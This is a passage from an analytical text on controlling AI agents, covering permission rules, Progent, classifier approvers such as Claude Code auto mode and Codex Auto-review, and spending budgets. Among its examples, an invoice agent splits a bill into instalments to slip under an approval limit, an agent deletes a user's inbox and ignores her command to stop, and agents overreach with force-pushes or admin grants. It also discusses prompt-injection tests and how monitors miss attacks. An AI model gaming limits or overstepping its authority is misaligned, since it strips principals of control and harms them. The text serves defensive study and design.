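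### A policy for an invoice agent

The owner of a small company wants an agent to pay the company's bills. The agent can read invoices and supplier records freely. She states four rules for everything else, and a program turns each rule into a test.

| Decision | What the owner says | What the software tests |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | "Pay small bills from our regular suppliers." | The payment is $2,000 or less, and the company has paid this supplier at least three times |
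| Refuse | "Never change a supplier's bank details." | The agent is trying to edit bank details |
| Ask | "Check with me about any other payment." | The first rule does not allow the payment |
| Ask | "Check with me about anything else." | The action changes or sends something, and no other rule covers it |

A stationery firm that the company pays every month sends a bill for $740, and the agent pays it without asking the owner. A roofer who has never worked for the company bills $1,200, so the owner gets a request to approve the payment. Then an email that seems to come from the stationery firm gives a new account number. The agent tries to update the record, but the software blocks the change. If the email is genuine, the owner has to make the change herself, but the rule also prevents a common kind of fraud.

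She did not foresee the fourth action. The company's regular printer sends a bill for $5,400, due that day. Payments over $2,000 need the owner's approval, so the agent pays in three instalments of $1,800, and all three go through.

Her own words would have covered this case, since $5,400 is not a small bill. But the program translated "bill" as "payment", and the difference didn't matter until the agent split a bill. A new kind of action, such as cancelling an order, would have caused less trouble because the last rule would have sent it to her. But a default rule doesn't help when an action satisfies an "allow" rule in a way the rule's author never considered.

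*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls this arrangement an "approval gate". The software applies the refusals first, then the permissions, and sends any action that neither covers to a person. The order matters when rules conflict. If the owner later allowed the agent to "keep supplier records up to date", it still could not change the bank details.

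### Sorting by reversibility and impact

Huang and Zhou decide which actions still need a person's approval by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Renaming a draft is easy to undo and nearly harmless, so the agent can go ahead. Deleting a customer database without a backup should go to a person, if the agent is allowed to do it at all. Mixed cases are harder. Nobody can unsend an email to a colleague, but it rarely does much harm. A shop can correct a wrong price in a minute, but customers may already have placed orders at that price.

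As with approval prompts, the facts that matter often lie outside the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which no list of forbidden commands can capture. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues weighed an action's risk and scope against the task and the agent's environment, so the same command might deserve different answers on a test machine and a live server.

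Software may also sort tools when it ought to sort actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* presents a program in which a language model labels each tool's likely consequences based on its description. The program doesn't consider what the agent is using the tool for, so a deletion tool gets the same label whether it deletes a scratch file or a year of accounts. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the program agreed with human reviewers about the main type of action for 90.0% and produced exactly the same set of action labels for 69.0%. The researcher deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on ordinary ones may be higher. The test did not cover misleading descriptions, which a supplier could write.

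Small harms can also add up. If 2% of the example fleet's 8,000 daily actions each wasted $20, the loss would be $3,200 a day. That exceeds the payment size at which the invoice policy requires the owner's approval, yet each action would count as low impact. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that individually safe actions may be dangerous together, and suggest spending caps and other limits in addition to the approval gate. They also warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

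Above all, an action's reversibility and impact do not show whether the principal wanted it. Paying the stationery firm and buying a software subscription the principal never requested may cost the same and be equally easy to cancel.

### Who writes the rules, and in what language

A software company can write one policy for all its users, but users want different things. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would not suit a traveller who books through a small specialist agency, or one who never wants to share her passport details.

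A survey of 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence the rules found three recurring aims. Twelve try to reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the task. Eleven express the rules in a formal language with an exact meaning. Twelve enforce the rules predictably, without relying on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three aims. Of the twelve that reduce effort, five also have predictable enforcement and two have formal rules, but none has both.

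The aims conflict because an instruction such as "pay small bills from our regular suppliers" is easy to write but inexact, while an exact formal rule is hard to write. A model can translate the instruction into a formal rule, but the user then has to trust the translation or learn enough of the formal language to check it. Michael and Roesner think a system could achieve all three aims because some proposals already combine two, but those proposals show only that the pairs are feasible.

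They also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. The products tended either to ask the user for approval very often or to decide automatically in ways the user could not see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. Users could switch off automatic review in Codex, but only for all tools at once.

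In the most troubling case, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen the setting "Needs approval". The browser's log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the product did not follow the rule the user had chosen. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so the user had no other way to make Claude ask. The products may have changed since, and the researchers could not inspect how they work internally.

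Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the rules users write themselves. They examined 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fourteen of the products supported written policies, which users mostly wrote in plain language in a file that the agent reads along with its other instructions. Nothing outside the agent enforced them, and Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. The formal languages in research papers offer much stronger enforcement, but all 13 papers on policies assume that a developer, an administrator, a security expert or a model writes the rules.

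*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* recounts an incident in which a plain-language rule failed. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Wang and colleagues somewhat overstate the gap, because their data include two kinds of user-written rule that software does enforce: Claude Code's list of blocked commands and the permission options in GitHub's Copilot. Both work because they name particular commands or tools. Users can therefore write enforceable rules about what an agent may use, but most of what they care about, such as "small bills" or "regular suppliers", still has to be translated into terms that software can enforce.

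### How Progent enforces a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model do the translating and uses ordinary software to limit the damage if the model makes a mistake. The software checks every tool call, which is a request from the agent to use a particular tool with particular details. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and may set conditions on the details. For example, a rule might allow messages only if the recipient is "alice". The software checks "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

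The model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose Alice asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email she sent herself. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of her recent emails to her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. So the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read recent email, look up her Slack name and post on Slack. Once the agent finds the name, the model limits Slack posts to that account.

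Some changes give the agent more freedom and others give it less. Progent applies a change automatically only if

A(new rules) ⊆ A(old rules)

where A is the set of all tool calls that a set of rules allows. To check this, it uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, the change can only have kept the agent's freedom the same or reduced it. Limiting Slack posts to one account passes this test. Adding the right to read email does not, so that change needs approval.

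One of Alice's messages contains a planted instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes a rule that allows this, the solver detects that the rule permits more than before, and the change waits for approval. If nobody approves it, the software blocks the email. The solver can't judge whether the wider permission is justified.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks, using OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. In one collection, AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. In the other, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. The researchers automatically approved every wider permission to imitate a careless user, so the results do not depend on anyone reading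 carefully.

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the first set of rules and every wider permission. But Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any malicious address. The experiment with planted commands suggests that real users would do much worse.

In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of rule changes needed approval. If each of the example fleet's 1,000 hourly actions led to one proposed change, a person would get 60 requests an hour, or about 33 minutes' work at 33.2 seconds each. There would be fewer requests if some actions led to no change, but each could take longer, because a request to widen a rule deserves more thought than a request to run one command.

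Newer agents are harder to fool even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without it and 0.5% with it. The tests measured resistance to planted instructions, not how well the rules matched what users wanted. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless and that a model can work out from it which actions the task needs, but they concede that an ambiguous request may produce rules that are too broad. If a user asked the agent to delete "old branches", the model could easily write a rule that let the agent delete the team's copies.

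She probably wouldn't notice, because in most of the configurations tested, Progent accepts the first set of rules without showing it to her. She has then agreed to a task, and a model has decided what that agreement permits. She gives policy-level consent only if she also reviews the rules.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent, arguing that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand and that changes written by a model depend too heavily on its instructions. The solver partly answers the second criticism, because no prompt wording can make a wider permission pass as a narrower one.

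In AgentSpec, another rule-based system, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "before a transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, ask the user". Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for household robots. When the rules flagged something as hazardous, they were right 95.56% of the time, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards. Someone who reviewed the rules would find little to object to, because the main problem was the hazards they didn't cover.

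### Whether people understand their own rules

Critics of rules can argue that someone who doesn't understand a prompt won't understand a rule either. If anything, rules are harder, because a prompt concerns one action with a known target, while the author of a rule has to imagine all the actions it might cover. Misunderstanding a rule can also lead to hundreds of mistakes instead of one.

Researchers could test this directly by having people write rules and then predict which actions on a list those rules would permit. Michael and Roesner describe no such test for any of the 21 proposals, so the evidence is indirect.

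*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports the most relevant experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The participants were split into three groups. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

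The rule-writers blocked 97 of the 245 overreach actions they faced, or about 40%. That rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than in the group with automatic review. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when prompted and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, so misunderstood rules were not the main cause of the lower rate.

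The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The study interprets this as reluctance to commit in advance, but the choice may have been sensible. In three of the four categories, some actions were part of the assigned task and others were overreach. "Never" would have blocked necessary work and "allow" would have let the overreach through, so only "ask" could separate the two. The categories described what an action does, but the participants needed to distinguish actions they had requested from those they hadn't.

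The rules didn't save much effort either. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but five actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically whatever the participants chose, so each participant's own rules removed only about two prompts. Including the time to set up the rules, participants didn't spend reliably less time supervising.

The result is also evidence against the idea that fewer prompts will restore attention. A participant who chose "ask" in every category saw 13 prompts, seven of them for overreach, while one who was asked to approve each action saw seven in 18. The higher share of overreach should have made it easier to catch, but the rule-writers caught less of it. The three groups' arrangements differed in several ways, so the study can't show why. People who had just chosen "ask" may have felt that the rules had already done some of the checking.

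Software could learn rules from past approvals so that people don't have to write them. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A system trained on Claude Code users, who approve well over 90% of requests, would mostly learn to approve. Two of the proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey update their rules from the user's decisions without letting the user prevent or reverse the change.

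### Testing rules on past actions

Defenders of policies can reply that people don't need to understand a rule in the abstract if they can see what it does. Before adopting her rules, the invoice owner could run them on last month's payments. She might learn that the agent would have paid 310 bills automatically, sent her 40 to review and refused two. If one of the 310 was a payment to a consultant whose contract she had ended, she would see that "regular supplier" didn't mean what she thought.

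This reply is persuasive because a list of actual payments is much easier to judge than the wording of a condition. The list also lets her correct a rule before it does harm, which she cannot do with a rule she adopts by clicking "don't ask again". The idea still needs a trial with users. Progent's solver would be a useful addition because it can compare two versions of a policy on every possible call, including calls that nobody has made yet. The owner could use this to check whether a small change of wording would let the agent do anything new.

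Past actions may not include rare mistakes, though. Suppose a certain kind of harmful action never appears among 8,000 past actions, a day's work for the example fleet. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate could still be as high as one in about 2,700, or three a day. The owner would need a much longer record to rule out such mistakes.

An agent may also behave differently once the rules apply. The instalments would not appear in last month's records, because the agent had no reason to split a bill before the $2,000 limit existed. Some systems encourage such workarounds. When Progent blocks a call, it tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps if the agent has made a mistake, but it also prompts the agent to look for another way to do what the rule was meant to prevent.

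### What the owner finds out

Like standing delegations, rules authorise actions well when they name the kind of action the principal has in mind. The owner clearly authorised the $740 payment to the stationery firm, but she did not meaningfully authorise the three instalments, even though the software allowed them.

Rules catch the errors their author foresaw. If a rule forbids changes to bank details, a tired reviewer cannot approve one at the end of a long day. Other errors get through unless a default rule catches them. For example, an agent allowed to make small payments to regular suppliers could pay the same $740 bill twice.

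Policies are weakest at showing the principal how the agent and the software have interpreted her words. Under an "allow" rule, she sees nothing before the agent acts. The owner would probably discover the instalments only on a bank statement. Even then, she could correct the rule only if the system let her, and just six of the 21 proposals clearly allow users to change or revoke permissions.

The owner is more likely to notice a misreading that makes a rule too strict than one that makes it too loose. If the program had taken "regular supplier" to mean one the company pays every month, she would get a prompt for each quarterly bill and would soon correct the mistake. If it had taken the phrase to mean anyone the company had ever paid, she would get fewer prompts and have no reason to look. Most of her corrections will therefore give the agent more freedom.

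## A second model as the approver

A language model could have applied the invoice owner's own words instead of a rule programmed from them. Given the instruction "pay small bills" and three payments of $1,800 to the same printer on the same day, it might have treated the payments as one large bill.

In 2026 the makers of several coding agents began to replace approval prompts with a classifier, which is a second language model. It reads the principal's messages and the agent's proposed action, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The principal no longer has to turn her wishes into exact rules, but a model now decides whether her wishes cover the action.

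### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, many actions never reach the classifier. Software immediately allows any commands permitted by the user's narrower allow-rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text search. The agent can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including other shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

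For the developer with the failing test, the agent would edit her source file without prompting her. The library upgrade would go to the classifier, which would have to decide whether her request to fix one test covers a change to every project on her machine.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Both stages should judge what an action does, not how the command looks. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents.

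The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse at catching overreaching actions. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because without their messages it had no evidence of consent.

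The classifier also checks the instructions when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. At that point it can still distinguish the user's request from what the main agent added, which the sub-agent can't do.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended and cannot ask, the process ends.

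### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

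The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose that ten of the example fleet's 1,000 actions an hour are harmful, and that these rates apply to all 1,000. The first stage alone would wrongly block 84 harmless actions an hour and miss fewer than one harmful one. With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block four and miss nearly two. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions, even though about one more harmful action an hour would get through in this example.

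The 17% rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage and to compare designs, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

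The company has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested these changes with artificial attacks, and the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% isn't comparable with the 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, whereas the 52 cases came from agents trying to be helpful.

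The limit of 20 blocks rarely brings in a person during ordinary work. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit, or 31 working days at the example fleet's pace. The limit would mostly alert the user when the agent kept attempting actions the classifier doesn't allow, though the agent may also ask her directly after a single block.

### A mistake about consent

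Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier changes. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one.

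The user consented to a tidier pull request, but whether she also consented to overwriting its history depends on what she had in mind, and perhaps on how her team works. A court applying agency law would ask whether the force-push was incidental to the task and whether a reasonable person in the agent's position would have thought she wanted it. The classifier has to resolve much the same questions from a few typed messages.

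Anthropic tried to solve the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. A more capable model would probably help where the conversation contains the answer and the classifier misses it. It would help less where the user never considered the question, because the conversation then contains no answer. Somebody has to ask her, and auto mode is meant to avoid that interruption.

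GitHub's Copilot leaves more of these questions to the user. Its assisted mode became generally available in October 2026, according to Thomas in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*. A model approves actions it considers clearly safe and refers the rest to a person. The model can therefore wrongly approve an action, but it can't refuse one on the user's behalf.

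### Harm in flagged sessions

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or more, where 7 was damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

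Users chose their own mode, which probably made manual approval look worse. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic collection of customer accounts, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, the most dangerous work ends up outside the auto mode group.

The flagging may have introduced another bias. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 380 manual ones, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that involved serious harm would be 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% in manual mode, even though the modes were equally harmful. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the systems also flagged those in which it had stopped a dangerous attempt. Anthropic doesn't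 report how many sessions it graded or what share it flagged in each mode.

Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt, under broad allow-rules that auto mode sets aside. The comparison may therefore partly measure harm from these old rules rather than from careless approvals. Randomly assigning developers to a mode would remove the bias from non-random assignment. Harm would also need to be counted across all sessions, to remove the bias from counting it in only some.

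### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit project files and run local commands but can't use the internet. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes a separate agent that answers those requests instead. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

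Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At those rates, the example fleet would send a person two or three requests a day, compared with 576 under manual approval.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Its agreement with users is weak evidence of good judgement, because one of OpenAI's reasons for building Auto-review was that people approve commands they don't fully understand.

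Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, uses a small, fast model to review the agent's actions. The model can open files before it decides, so it can read an unfamiliar script as well as the command that runs it. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from Cursor's own developers and on artificial dangerous cases, but don't say what share of the dangerous actions it caught. They also reran the same cases, because a model, unlike an exact rule, can give a different answer each time. Mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, usually meant that the instructions were unclear.

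| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools and project edits | Actions inside the sandbox | Actions covered by allowlists or a sandbox |
| What the approver can see | User's messages and agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results | The action in context and the project's files |
| Share blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | About 1% of reviewed requests | About 4% of reviewed actions |
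| Default | Yes, in the terminal and VS Code | No, as of September 2026 | For new users only |

The shares blocked don't show which approver is strictest, because each product sends it a different selection of actions.

Auto mode went from an option to the default in less than five months. It reached the $20-a-month Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

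OpenAI has been more cautious with its customers than with its own staff. By April, Auto-review accounted for most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes). In September, the Chinese version of OpenAI's permissions page, *权限*, still recommended starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in the settings before they could choose it.

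### Who has consented

Supporters of automatic approval compare it with what people actually do, and in the experiment with planted commands, the classifier caught far more of them than the testers did. They can add that a reflexive click isn't much consent either. Auto mode also adds a check to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that used to start with permission checks switched off.

In March, Anthropic said auto mode was for people who skip permission checks and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. By August it had made auto mode the default for careful reviewers too. The experiment helps justify the change if careful reviewers are rare, but it doesn't show that the change benefits them.

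A critic can still object that the principal hasn't consented to the individual act. A classifier has no authority of its own, so it can't consent for her and can only judge whether she has already consented. If it wrongly allows a force-push that she didn't consent to, the action is unauthorised even though the system approved it.

She may instead have consented to the arrangement. Someone who turns on auto mode knowing how it works is like a biobank donor who agrees to let a committee review future studies. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writes that he made this choice himself in June and accepted responsibility for it, but he points out that a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it".

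European data-protection law requires a clear affirmative action for consent, and leaving a default in place wouldn't meet that standard. Anthropic does show a notice, and a user can return to manual approval with one keyboard shortcut. Manual approval was also a default that most users never chose, but even an unread prompt gives the user a chance to refuse each action, while under auto mode she has to know to change the setting. In a company, an administrator may make that decision for everyone, which is reasonable if the company is the principal.

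Automatic approvers can also block actions the user has explicitly approved. Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Codex, a user can ask for a refused action to go ahead once, but the request returns to the reviewer, which may refuse again. These refusals limit what the user can do through the agent, but they threaten consent less than wrong approvals, which can commit her to something she hasn't agreed to.

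### Whether the approver is independent

Auto mode uses a Claude model to judge a Claude agent, and OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent. If both models interpret "clean up old branches" to include the team's shared branches, the approver will allow the deletion. An approver that shares the agent's reading every time would miss all the resulting harmful actions, rather than 17% of them.

Anthropic's 17% figure reflects some of this problem, because the 52 test cases were actions its agents had really tried to take. A classifier that shared all the agents' misjudgements would have missed nearly all of them. OpenAI's 90.3% is less informative because it comes from artificial cases. Neither figure counts misreadings that the people who labelled the cases also overlooked. A better test would give the same real cases to approvers from several companies and compare which ones each missed.

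The maker also writes the default list of dangerous actions, decides how readily the approver blocks them and publishes most of the evidence that it works. It also benefits from fewer interruptions. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a newer product in which Anthropic's agents review code changes, fix them and approve those that the customer's policy allows. In one example, Claude wrote, reviewed and approved a correction to some documentation, and a documentation reviewer also signed off on it.

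The agent's maker is well placed to build the approver because it has the incident records and knows how the agent tends to fail. Outsiders can also check some of the work, since OpenAI publishes its reviewer's instructions and Claude Code users can print the default rules and change them.

Outside testing provides less evidence that the approver itself helps. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could mislead its agents, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks switched off, so the result mostly reflects how well the agents resisted on their own. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which is clearer evidence that the extra controls help. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version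 of Auto-review after the test.

Willison would still rather limit what an agent can reach than rely on a model to judge each action. OpenAI doesn't claim that its reviewer guarantees security or that it's designed to protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* objects that users are leaving the decision to an AI that, as OpenAI admits, "can make mistakes". People can make mistakes too, so the admission alone doesn't show whether a person or a model is the better reviewer.

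### Taking the decision back

Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and still advises users to review such changes themselves. The customers in Vorwerck's article also review some actions themselves. The Gusto engineer checks each action on live systems by hand because, he says, "you're still responsible for what happens". An engineer at the vehicle company Nuro reviews comments on colleagues' code before his agent sends them, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers, but their exceptions are sensible because they cover actions that affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent.

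The advice works only if the user knows in advance which work is high-stakes. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it. Few people would have switched to manual approval for that request.

A written rule helps with foreseeable cases. Claude Code users can require an approval prompt for a particular tool in every mode, so a developer could always approve deployments herself without having to remember to change the setting.

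For less predictable cases, a classifier can decide when to involve people. Anthropic's Claude Code team does this with code changes, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. Low-risk changes that pass automated checks need no human approval, medium-risk changes need approval from one person, and high-risk changes need approval from two. A second classifier can send a change to a person even when the first rates it as low-risk. People then have more time for the remaining changes, but they still depend on a model to identify the important ones.

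### Which jobs survive

An automatic approver is best at catching errors, because it can examine the thousandth action as closely as the first. It won't catch a mistake in a project file if edits to those files skip review, and it may lack a fact that only the user knows, such as that customers now depend on the "test" database.

The user has still authorised an action if her words name it. If she asks the agent to delete all branches older than a year from the shared server, the classifier only has to compare the command with her request, but if she says "clean up old branches", it has to infer what she would have agreed to. The wording of her first message then determines what she has authorised, as her answer to a prompt used to, though she may not have written it with that in mind.

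The classifier mostly doesn't do the third job, which is to show the user how the agent has interpreted her instruction. If the classifier blocks the deletion of the shared branches, it sends its explanation to the agent, which may then delete only the local ones and report that it has finished. The user may get what she wanted without learning that her request had two meanings. If the classifier allows the deletion, she may learn of the misreading only when a colleague notices that a branch is missing.

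## Budgets for money, actions and irreversible steps

An action budget, such as a cap of five deletions a day, limits the damage even if no human or model judges the individual action correctly. If an agent and its automatic approver both take "clean up old branches" to include the team's shared branches, the cap would still save most of them.

The principal sets a budget by choosing a unit, a cap and a period, such as $500 of refunds a day. Software outside the agent keeps count and holds any action that would take the total over the cap. A person then decides whether to renew the budget, raise it or end the work. Claude Code applies a budget of this kind to blocked actions, returning to manual approval after 20 in a session.

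### Totals instead of single acts

A rule applies to each action separately, while a budget limits their total. The invoice agent got around its $2,000 rule by paying a $5,400 bill in three instalments of $1,800. If the owner had also capped unapproved payments at $3,000 a day, the second instalment would have brought the total to $3,600, and the software would have held it. But the cap would also hold a legitimate bill at the end of a busy day, and it would still allow $2,900 in payments to a fraudster.

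The unit determines which harms a budget can limit.

| Unit | Example of a cap | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 of refunds a day | The agent leaks a file, which costs nothing to send |
| Actions | 200 commands a day | One command deletes a whole database |
| Rate | 10 messages a minute | The agent sends wrong messages slowly all week |
| Records changed | 100 emails deleted a day | The agent deletes the 20 that mattered |
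| Irreversible steps | Three a day | The software mistakes a permanent change for a reversible one |

To enforce a budget for irreversible steps, the software has to recognise which steps nobody can undo, and that is no easier than it was for rules. If the cap is zero, the agent has to ask before each one, which is case-by-case approval.

### How much can go wrong before anyone steps in

A budget puts an upper limit on the damage:

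loss before anyone steps in ≤ the smaller of (cap) and (rate × time × harm per action)

Suppose the example fleet handles customer refunds of up to $50, and a fault makes every action a wrong refund for the full amount. The 50 agents would pay out $50,000 an hour, or $400,000 in an eight-hour day. If each agent had a cap of $500 a day, all of them would stop after half an hour. If a supervisor switched them off after 15 minutes, the loss would be $12,500 and the caps would make no difference.

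A manager who reads that each agent has a limit of $500 a day may not realise that 50 agents can still lose $25,000 a day between them. One fault can easily affect all of them, because they probably run the same model with the same instructions. The agents therefore need a shared limit as well as individual ones.

The shared cap can also be much lower than the sum of the individual caps. Suppose each agent normally refunds $80 a day, with a standard deviation of $70, and the agents' totals vary independently. A cap three standard deviations above the average would be $290 for one agent, which adds up to $14,500 for 50 agents. A shared cap set the same way would be about $5,500, because one agent's busy day offsets another's quiet one. With that shared cap, the faulty fleet would stop in under seven minutes.

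A shared cap alone is not enough either, because one agent can use all of it. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a paper on how people and AI systems share resources, recounts an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's budget for model use. With both a per-agent cap and a shared cap, a single faulty refund agent could pay out at most $500, and all 50 together at most $5,500.

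### Keeping count across agents

Agents that act at the same time can overspend a shared budget even if each one checks it first. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with three agents whose model calls cost 23 units each, against a shared cap of 60. Each agent checked the balance, saw enough left and made its call before the others had recorded theirs. Together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs in practice.

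The remedy is to reserve the money before the action and return what is left afterwards. When the agents reserved money one at a time, they never exceeded the cap. But each had to reserve 31 units to be safe, so only one could go ahead, although the budget would have covered two calls. Dividing the budget equally also prevented overspending, but only because each agent's 20 units were too few for a call. When Khan raised the total to 100, all three agents ran and again spent 69.

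Refunds are easier to cap than model use, because the agent knows the amount before it pays. The cost of a model call depends on how much text the model produces, so software that checks only after each call can't stop a single call from exceeding the cap. Ye and Tan (2026) report in *Agent Contracts* that their software halted an agent after the agent had used 56,000 tokens, against a cap of 40,000.

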